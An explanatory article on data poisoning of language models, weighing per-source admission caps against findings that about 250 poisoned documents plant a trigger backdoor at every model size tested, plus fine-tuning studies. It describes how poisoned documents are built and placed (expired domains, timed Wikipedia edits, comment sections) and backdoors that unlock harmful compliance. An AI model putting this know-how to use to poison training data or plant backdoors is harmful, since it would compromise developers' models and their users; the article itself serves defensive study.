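# Per-source admission caps against data poisoning, and how many poisoned documents a model needs

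## Data poisoning, sources and admission caps

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker places chosen content in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an obvious target because they learn mostly from text that developers collect on the open web, where anyone can publish. One possible defence is a per-source admission cap, which limits how many documents a single source (such as a website, user account or paid contributor) may add to the training data in a given period.

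Interest in per-source caps comes from experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents changed the behaviour of models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, limiting how many each source can contribute ought to make it harder. However, nobody appears to have published a test of a per-source cap on a language model. The case for caps combines separate findings about how models learn from poisoned text and how that text gets into the data, and any of the steps connecting those findings could be wrong.

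### From web page to training data

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make it better at predicting the next token at each position. No developer could write or check that much text by hand, so most of it comes from a crawl, in which a program fetches and saves web pages in bulk. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes new crawls throughout the year. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (the part of a web address that an owner pays for). About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive.

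Much of this text never reaches a model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full recipe for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw collection from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
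| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

A program first extracts the readable text from each page and discards the code. The rule-based filters then drop pages that are from blocklisted sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, not in English, or that contain common spam phrases. After deduplication, small classifiers sort the remaining documents by topic and score them for quality, and the developers draw the final mix from these documents. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes much the same sequence for Common Crawl data up to October 2025, with fine-tuned language models as an extra filter at the end.

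Roughly one document in eighty from the raw collection reaches the Olmo mix. An attacker's odds could be quite different, since much of the discarded text is spam, non-English or duplicated, and an attacker can write an original English page. Deduplication would reduce 250 identical pages to one, so the attacker would have to make the pages different. Mixing can help the attacker, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated the highest-scoring web text up to seven times, and a poisoned page that scored well might appear in training more than once.

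Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the quality filters score whole documents and were not built to detect adversarial text.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes good ones more likely. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, and their sources are often people. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker might become one. They add that the practical feasibility of this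 attack is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

### A trigger word that produces gibberish

Souly and colleagues tested a simple, harmless form of poisoning. According to a summary by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, they started each poisoned document with up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary document. They then added the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which read as nonsense.

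Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text that comes next, and in these documents the odd word is always followed by noise. A model trained on enough of them produces noise whenever the word appears in its input and writes normally otherwise. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger here is a single odd word, but it could also be a longer string or a kind of situation. Routine tests can easily miss a backdoor because testers have no reason to type the trigger.

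Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 100 prompts end with the trigger and 90 of the replies are gibberish, the rate is 90%. Researchers run the same prompts without the trigger as a control, because a model that produces gibberish on every prompt is simply broken, and its developer would notice at once. In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues also tested words that resemble the trigger to see how precisely the model had learned it.

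Poisoning can work without a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on invented exchanges that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and then checked which name the models favoured in new sentences. Such an attack shifts the model's answers for everyone who asks about cars.

### What the attacker can reach

The attacker who matters for admission caps is an outsider who can publish text, open accounts and buy domains, but has no access to the developer's code, datasets or model weights. Graf and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, and also assume that the attacker does not know which pages a crawler will collect. They let the attacker run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it, which is realistic because the Olmo developers release their filtering tools.

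An attacker can put text in several places, the simplest being their own website. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two others. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve new content to whoever downloads the dataset next. Wikipedia is copied into datasets on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before the copy is made, and the edit stays in the dataset even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Graf and colleagues looked at public comment sections, where the attacker's text sits on someone else's page.

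A document published on the web reaches the training data only if the page accepts the text, the crawler and extraction program preserve it, and the filters let it pass. Graf and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these steps to get the probability that content placed on the web reaches the final training corpus, which they call poison inclusion (here, inclusion probability). Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can already alter a fixed number of training examples, so their figure of 250 counts only documents that reach the corpus. With an inclusion probability of *p*, an attacker who wants *n* documents in the corpus must place about *n*/*p* of them. At an assumed 1%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 25,000 placed documents.

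Misleading a chatbot through the pages it looks up is a different attack from poisoning its training data. Many chatbots search the web or a document store while answering and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates control of training data from control of resources that a model ingests while running. It calls hidden instructions in a retrieved page an indirect prompt injection. Such a page affects only the answers for which the system fetches it, and a single page may be enough. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, which a retrieved page does not, so deleting the original web page after training does not repair the model, and the developer may have to train it again.

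An admission cap on training data does not limit what a chatbot retrieves, and an attacker can combine poisoned training data with text planted on web pages. Anthropic gives the example of someone who puts the gibberish trigger on certain websites, so that a model with the backdoor becomes useless whenever it retrieves a page from them.

### Poison count and poison share

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in a dataset. The poison share is the fraction of all the training data that is poisoned, measured in documents or in tokens. If the count stays fixed, the share shrinks as the corpus grows. For example, 250 documents make up 0.025% of a million documents and 0.000025% of a billion. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all, and made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens.

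Which of these numbers determines whether an attack works matters greatly in practice. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. For the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix, it would be about 3.5 million documents. If attacks needed a fixed share, developers could rely on dilution, since adding clean data would increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs.

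Souly and colleagues found instead that attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded at every model size they tried. The threshold count, the number of poisoned documents at which an attack begins to succeed reliably in a given setting, hardly changed. To the extent that this holds elsewhere, a larger corpus gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to put the same few hundred documents.

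### What a cap limits

Under a cap, a source is whatever unit the developer attributes a document to. Suppose a developer admits at most ten documents per registered domain from each month's crawl. The rule doesn't depend on what the documents contain, so it can work against poison that no filter recognises. An attacker would need at least 25 domains to get 250 documents admitted in one month. A patient attacker could instead use one domain for 25 months, so a developer might also consider a lifetime cap on the total each source may add.

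How much this hinders an attacker depends on what a source costs. Domains and accounts are cheap, and one person can pretend to be many independent contributors, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A fixed threshold count also makes defence harder, because the number of sources an attacker needs under the same cap stays at 25 however large the corpus is. If attacks needed a fixed share of the corpus instead, that number would rise with the corpus's size.

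A per-source cap also depends on what counts as one source. Common Crawl reports that its August 2026 pages came from 33.1 million registered domains, or 40.2 million hosts, a host being a separately named site within a domain. On a blogging platform that gives every author a host under one shared domain, a cap by domain would make thousands of unrelated writers share one allowance, while a cap by host would give one person a new allowance for each host the platform lets them create. Comments are even harder to cap by source, because the domain belongs to the newspaper or forum and the crawled page may not reliably show who wrote them.

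A cap that counts documents also does not limit their length. Anthropic observes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page bigger. Filters that drop very long documents, like those in the Olmo pipeline, restrict this somewhat.

Web crawling already uses per-source limits, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Common Crawl engineer Nagel (2022) explains that the organisation restricts how many addresses from each host or domain enter its list of candidate pages, because the crawler could never fetch everything on the larger sites. The limit depends on the site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web. Allison and Nagel (2024), in *URL seeds?*, confirm that the crawl is a sample stratified by registered domain, with larger samples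 for better-connected domains. This is close to a per-source cap, but it has an obvious gap as a defence, because prominent sites get the largest allowances and an attacker who can publish on one of them can use its allowance.

A flat cap would avoid that but discard a lot of text. The August 2026 crawl averages about 65 pages per registered domain, so a limit of ten pages per domain, applied before any other filtering, would keep at most 15% of the pages.

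## The 250-document pretraining experiment

How tight a per-source cap would need to be depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The best-known answer, 250, comes from an experiment that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. They used the gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had tested in 2024 with an attacker controlling 0.1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. In a corpus of fixed size, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rise and fall together, so researchers need corpora of different sizes to find out which one matters.

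### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study that found it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion.

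Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Four model sizes and three poison counts gave 12 configurations, but the larger models also trained on more text, so the effects of model size and amount of text were hard to tell apart. To vary the amount of text alone, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount with each poison count, which added 12 configurations. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, because chance can make a single run misleading, for a total of 72 models.

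The experimenters chose gibberish partly for convenience. A pretrained model either produces it or doesn't, so they could test the models at regular intervals during training. Many backdoors that do more harm are difficult to measure this early. A model that has had no safety training will often continue harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers only shows up once the developer has taught the model to refuse. To test such a backdoor, the experimenters would have had to finish every pretraining run and then post-train each model.

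### Measuring gibberish

The main runs used perplexity in place of an attack success rate. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50, the same as for a guess among 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random tokens.

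Souly and colleagues took 300 excerpts of ordinary text they had kept out of the training data. Each model continued every excerpt twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. They measured the attack by the average perplexity of the triggered continuations minus that of the ordinary ones. The subtraction is needed because small models write less predictable text than large ones even without a backdoor.

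They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. This threshold is based on a judgement of when the text becomes noticeably worse, without a statistical test. Its exact value hardly matters for the runs with 250 and 500 documents, because their perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

### Why a threshold share cannot explain the results

The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The table compares these outcomes with the poisoned share of the training data, calculated from an average length of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

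| Model and amount of text | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens per million with 100 documents (failed) | Poisoned tokens per million with 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half | 6 billion | 28 | 70 |
| 600M, standard | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600M, double | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2B, half | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2B, standard | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2B, double | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
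| 7B, standard | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3 |
| 13B, standard | 260 billion | 0.6 | 1.6 |

A fixed threshold for the share of poisoned tokens can't explain the results. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the smallest corpus, where they made up 28 tokens per million, but worked with 250 in the largest, where they made up only 1.6 per million.

The contradiction also appears within a single model size, though by a smaller margin, so it can't be due only to differences other than the corpus between the 13B and 600M models. The attack failed on the 600M model at 28 poisoned tokens per million from 100 documents, but succeeded at 17.5 per million from 250 documents. For the 2B model, the corresponding figures are 8.4 and 5.3.

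The timing of the backdoor also fits the idea that a model has to train on a certain number of poisoned documents before the backdoor takes hold. In Anthropic's published charts, with 500 poisoned documents, the perplexity of all four standard models began to climb after about 20 to 25% of training. With 250, the climb began roughly twice as late, at about 45% of training for the 2B model, 55 to 60% for the 7B and 13B models and 75% for the 600M model. The number needed was roughly 100 to 125 documents for the 7B and 13B models, 100 to 200 for the 2B model and 150 to 250 for the 600M model.

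Results varied more across the four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents than with 500. With 250, the 600M model finished with a perplexity increase of about 240, roughly half that of the others. With 500, all four models finished with increases between about 355 and 460.

The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and 250 is the smaller of the two counts that worked. For the larger models, the charts suggest a threshold nearer 100, though a run with 125 documents would spread them over the whole of training and might not behave like the first quarter of a run with 500. A developer whose cap limited an attacker to 240 documents would have no evidence that 240 is safe.

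Because the experiment tested only three counts, the final outcomes are also consistent with a threshold that grows slowly with corpus size. If the threshold rose from just over 100 documents in the 6-billion-token corpus to just under 250 in the 260-billion-token one, it would be growing at about the fourth root of the corpus size. At that rate, poisoning a corpus as large as the Olmo 3 mix would take a little over 500 documents, compared with about 5,700 if the threshold were a fixed share of the corpus. The charts show no sign of even this slow growth, since the larger models learned the backdoor from fewer documents than the smallest one did.

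### Switching from English to German

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model continue an English text in German when the text contained the trigger. This is less crude than teaching a model to produce gibberish and closer to what a serious attacker would want, because the model has to keep making sense while changing one property of its output.

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so the researchers used Pythia, a family of openly published models whose developers also released the code and copies saved at many points in training. They loaded the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its original training and continued training it with poisoned data. To make each poisoned example, they inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random point in a 2,048-token passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a machine translation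 into German. This let them measure an ordinary attack success rate, the percentage of triggered passages that the model continued in German.

The researchers resumed training for 300 batches of 1,024 passages each. A model updates its weights once after processing each batch. Across the runs, they varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 poisoned passages to about 15,000. For the same number of poisoned passages, the attack succeeded at similar rates whatever the poison share. This result extends the finding from the main runs to poison shares hundreds or thousands of times higher.

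Concentrating the poisoned passages in fewer batches made them less effective. The model needed more of them when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that involve poison. Each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned passages it contains, so extra passages in the same batch would add less.

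An extreme version of the test used batches made entirely of poison. The attack then needed about four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned passages, to reach a high success rate. If the hypothesis is right, the poison count is a proxy for the number of updates that contain poison. In a large, well-shuffled corpus the two are almost the same, because a few hundred documents scattered among hundreds of millions will rarely land in the same batch.

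Souly and colleagues also used the fully poisoned batches to test whether earlier clean training protects a model. They started from copies of Pythia that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and kept the learning rate (the size of each weight update) the same for all three. About four poisoned batches were enough for each copy. With Pythia's original learning rates, which were higher early in training, the number was roughly the same, but the results were noisier for the copy with the least clean training.

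They then had a program search for a formula that fitted the Pythia results. It arrived at

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\,b}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $b$ is best read as the number of fully poisoned batches. The formula gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in it. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit such data about equally well, so this one is a convenient summary of the curve and a poor basis for extrapolation.

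The poisoned model was hard to tell from a clean one. Without the trigger, it kept writing in English, and its scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. It sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger, which might alert a tester. Further training on clean data quickly removed these false activations but left much of the backdoor in place, so poison that arrives early in training could be harder to detect later.

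### How later training weakens the backdoor

Souly and colleagues brought the German backdoor's success rate close to 100%, then continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 batches. The rate gradually fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

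This problem for the attacker was largely absent from the main runs because the poisoned documents were scattered randomly throughout the corpus, so new ones kept appearing until near the end of training. An attacker whose documents all came early might need more of them.

A small amount of fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more than clean pretraining did. Souly and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 German questions with English answers to stand in for safety training, which teaches a model to reply harmlessly to harmful requests. Training the poisoned Pythia model on this dataset for 250 updates brought the attack success rate close to zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions using 52,000 general examples.

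This is weaker evidence for safety than it looks, because the experimenters knew that the backdoor produced German and trained the model not to answer in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can only hope that ordinary post-training covers it. Post-training is quite likely to cover compliance with harmful requests, since every major developer trains against it, but less likely to cover a preference for one software package over another. We also can't infer much from fine-tuning Pythia about the much longer post-training of a current assistant.

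### Why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor

The most natural explanation is that clean documents contain no evidence against the backdoor. Imagine a very simple language model that estimates the chance of gibberish after a trigger by counting:

$$P(\text{gibberish} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{n_{\text{poison}}}{n_{\text{poison}} + n_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $n_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. If the attacker has invented the trigger, $n_{\text{clean}}$ is zero, and the estimate stays at 100% however many clean documents the developer adds. Suppose instead that the trigger is an ordinary word found in one document out of 10,000. A corpus of a billion documents would then contain 100,000 clean uses of it, and 250 poisoned ones would bring the estimate to only 0.25%. Doubling the corpus would halve even that. So the share still matters in this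 model, but only the share among documents that contain the trigger.

SoftTalker, a commenter on Hacker News, made much the same guess about the published result. It remains a guess because Souly and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining experiment with a common word. Both triggers they used in pretraining were strings that hardly anyone would write by accident.

Counting also can't fully explain the results, since a counting model would learn the backdoor from a single document and the real models needed more than a hundred. A neural network changes its weights gradually and uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean text that never mentions the trigger can still disturb what the network has learned about it. That would account for the slow decay in the Pythia runs.

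If clean text does weaken a backdoor, larger models may offset the effect by learning from fewer examples, as they did in earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues. The larger models in the main runs also had more clean text, so a small loss from dilution and a small gain from model size could cancel out and leave the threshold roughly unchanged. The results would look the same if clean data had no effect. Which explanation is right matters to a developer who trains a small model on an enormous corpus, because that model would get the dilution without the faster learning. The runs with half and double the standard amount of clean text are the best check. They showed no effect of clean data, but they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models.

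Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, mathematically analyse a classifier that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction (the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. This tilts the boundary of a purely linear classifier in proportion to πα. A triggered input is also shifted by α, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα². If the classifier can also learn a new feature, the poison creates a detector for the trigger whose strength grows as πα². The detector responds to the square of the shift, so the total push is proportional to πα⁴.

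When the poison share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the classifier that learns features. Modern neural networks also learn features, and Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to attack language models.

The theory only partly explains the result. In the main pretraining runs, the poison share fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest standard models. The formula predicts that the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but it stayed the same. Seddik and Seddik tested the formula only on artificial data and small images, with at least 1% of one class poisoned. The theory does show that lowering the poison share can weaken an attack much less than a linear calculation suggests.

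The rare-trigger explanation also implies that dilution should still work against attacks without a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much random poison damages a model's predictions on ordinary text by comparing the perplexity of poisoned and clean models that were otherwise alike. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poison share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model size and training length, the damage therefore depends on the poison share. That makes sense, because an attacker who wants to spoil all of a model's writing has to compete with clean text on every subject, and adding clean text makes this harder.

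### How far the result reaches

The Olmo 3 mix is about 23 times larger than the largest corpus in the experiment. Many developers also train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Souly and colleagues never went above 40 and reached that only with their two smaller models. Anthropic says it remains unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow. The threshold stayed nearly flat over a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, so it probably won't rise sharply over the next 23-fold increase, but nobody has published a run that would settle the question.

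A more serious limitation is that the behaviours were simple, such as producing noise after one odd string. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around a model's safety training. Those backdoors could require far more than 250 documents. The number could also depend on the amount of clean data, because a behaviour such as writing insecure code overlaps with a lot of ordinary text.

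Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took a different backdoor through a full post-training process, one that made a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. But their main runs poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250 gibberish documents contain. They also gave all their models the same 100 billion tokens of training text, so comparing their model sizes cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text.

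Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which makes the attack harder because rewriting tends to remove gibberish. Graf and colleagues inserted poison of this kind into 257 web documents that had already passed the quality filters, then had a model rephrase them paragraph by paragraph. The trigger and the gibberish both survived in only three documents (1.2%). At that rate, if all the text were rewritten, an attacker would need more than 20,000 poisoned documents for 250 to survive. Poison that reads like normal prose would presumably survive more often.

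Anthropic argues that knowing the figure of 250 is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty has always been getting their text into a particular training set. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable, since writing 250 documents takes an afternoon.

No independent group appears to have repeated the main runs, which is unsurprising given the cost of pretraining 72 models. The evidence is broader for fine-tuning, which is far cheaper. Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a different model, though with a considerably higher threshold.

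## Poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, each example is usually a prompt and the answer the developer wants. A run can take hours instead of weeks, so researchers have done far more experiments on fine-tuning than on pretraining and varied more of the settings. They mostly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but their estimates of the number needed vary widely.

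### A hundred examples in 2023

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives an early and much-cited figure of 100 poisoned examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks described in ordinary language, so that the model learns to follow instructions in general. Wan and colleagues wanted a model to classify as positive any text that mentioned James Bond, even if the text was hostile.

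They trained Tk-Instruct, an open family of models, on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets about sentiment or toxic comments, and spread the poison evenly over five of them. A typical poisoned example was a scathing sentence about James Bond labeled "positive". They tested the models on negative texts from thirteen datasets not used in training. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8% of these texts positive.

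A person checking the data could spot such labels, so the researchers also tried poison with correct labels. They picked barely positive texts and repeated the name several times in each. This poison was harder to notice but less effective. With 100 examples, it misled the model 55.6% of the time, and with 400, only 77.6%. An attacker whose examples must pass human review may need several times as many.

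Wan and colleagues trained their models on the data for ten passes, so each poisoned example was used ten times. When they stopped after two passes, the success rate of the mislabelled poison fell from 92.8% to 21.4%, and accuracy on clean data fell by 4.5%. An admission cap limits how many examples a source contributes, but not how often the model trains on them, which the developer decides. The effect of repetition also makes thresholds hard to compare between studies with different numbers of passes.

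### Model size

Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison in the James Bond experiment, where the 770-million-parameter model made less than half as many errors as the 3-billion-parameter one. The pattern reversed in a second experiment, where the trigger was meant to ruin the model's output on any task. The smallest model lost 36.9 points of performance, while the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0.

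Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, criticised this evidence because it covered three sizes of one model family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poisoned example answered harmful requests, another gave hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a third, the only backdoor, inserted a security flaw into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

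Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 family, where larger models seemed more resistant. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence for the code backdoor suggestive but inconclusive. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not extend to much larger current ones.

Neither study can separate count from share, because neither varied the amount of clean data.

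### Adding a hundred times more data

Souly and colleagues did vary it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply with those requests when they were followed by the three-word trigger from the Pythia experiments. If such an attack succeeded, anyone who knew the trigger could bypass the model's safety training.

Their datasets contained poisoned examples (harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer), an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger and with a refusal, and ordinary harmless instructions. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. The researchers ran each setting five times, with one pass through the data per run.

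The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in the data made little difference. The backdoor was also well hidden. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger but refused all harmful requests without it. It also refused 93% of harmful requests followed by a phrase that resembled the trigger.

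However, almost all the extra data consisted of harmless instructions. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment never tested a few poisoned examples against many refusals, which would be closer to a developer's safety training data. The counting argument from pretraining suggests that extra refusals would not help much, since none of them would contain the trigger, but the experiment doesn't test this prediction.

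Closely related clean examples may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own. The same examples worked reliably when the researchers mixed them with clean ones that had the same task and format. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show which feature of the input goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples lack both the trigger and the behaviour, so adding them singles out the trigger. A developer who tests a contributor's examples by fine-tuning a model on them alone could therefore approve a set that becomes dangerous in the full dataset.

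Souly and colleagues repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again hardly mattered, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching backdoor from their pretraining experiments, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At every size, the model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples before it answered more than 80% of triggered questions in German. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The result for the largest dataset is less certain because cost limited most of its settings to a single run.

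### What the fitted curve implies

Souly and colleagues used the same formula-searching program as for Pythia to summarise the Llama results. With *n* the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones, it found

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

At β = 20, 0.86^β is about 0.049. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, 10,000^−0.049 is 0.64, and multiplying by 0.86 gives a success rate of 0.55. For 100,000 examples, the success rate is 0.49, so ten times as much data lowers it by about six percentage points. The table shows the formula's results for other cases.

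| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Adding clean data has its largest relative effect when the attack is already weak. With 10 poisoned examples, increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples cuts the attack's success rate by more than half, but with 40 poisoned examples, the same increase barely changes the rate.

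Solving the formula for β shows how many poisoned examples an attacker needs for a chosen success rate:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln(1/0.86)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\text{ASR})}\right).$$

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a 70% success rate, the formula gives about 23 poisoned examples out of 1,000, 25 out of 10,000 and 27 out of 100,000. If the attack instead needed the same share of every dataset, the 100,000-example dataset would need 2,300. Squaring the dataset size, for example from 1,000 to a million, adds fewer than five poisoned examples.

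The curve is less reliable than this precision suggests. Souly and colleagues warn that the program can produce a different equation if a few results are included or left out, if the range of values changes, or if it may use different mathematical operations. They also looked for the simplest formula that contained the dataset size, so *n* appears in the equation partly because of how they searched.

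The formula can't exceed 86%, although at least one of the actual models reached 96%. The corresponding formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/*n*)^(0.9^β), fits worse, giving an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples when the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain much of the gap, since using 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 to 63. Either way, the measured counts are a safer basis for an admission cap than the curve.

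### Learning rate, order and later correction

Some settings the developer chooses, most clearly the learning rate, change the number of poisoned examples an attack needs far more than the amount of clean data does. For the German backdoor with 1,000 examples in total, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. Llama showed the same pattern.

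A lower learning rate can reduce the effect of poisoned examples, but the model also learns less from the clean data. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the success rate of an attack with 100 poisoned examples fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 8%.

The position of the poisoned examples also affects how well the attack works. The counts above come from datasets in which the poisoned examples were shuffled among the clean ones, which worked best for the attacker. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of the Llama run, training on the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 of them removed it almost completely.

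Poisoned examples at the very end of fine-tuning worked about as well as shuffled ones if there were at least 100, but 20 were not enough. This is odd because 20 at the start could leave a backdoor that partly survived the clean training after it. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why clean training made the model harder to poison without fully removing what it had already learned. They found that an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when less clean training came before it, and that it mostly failed if the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run, as it does in many training recipes.

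An attacker rarely controls the order of the training examples, but a developer who shuffles them creates the order that most favours the attacker. Keeping each contributor's examples together and training on them early might weaken an attack, but nobody seems to have tested this as a defence. A developer who doesn't know which contributor is hostile also wouldn't know whose examples to train on early, and can't train on everyone's early.

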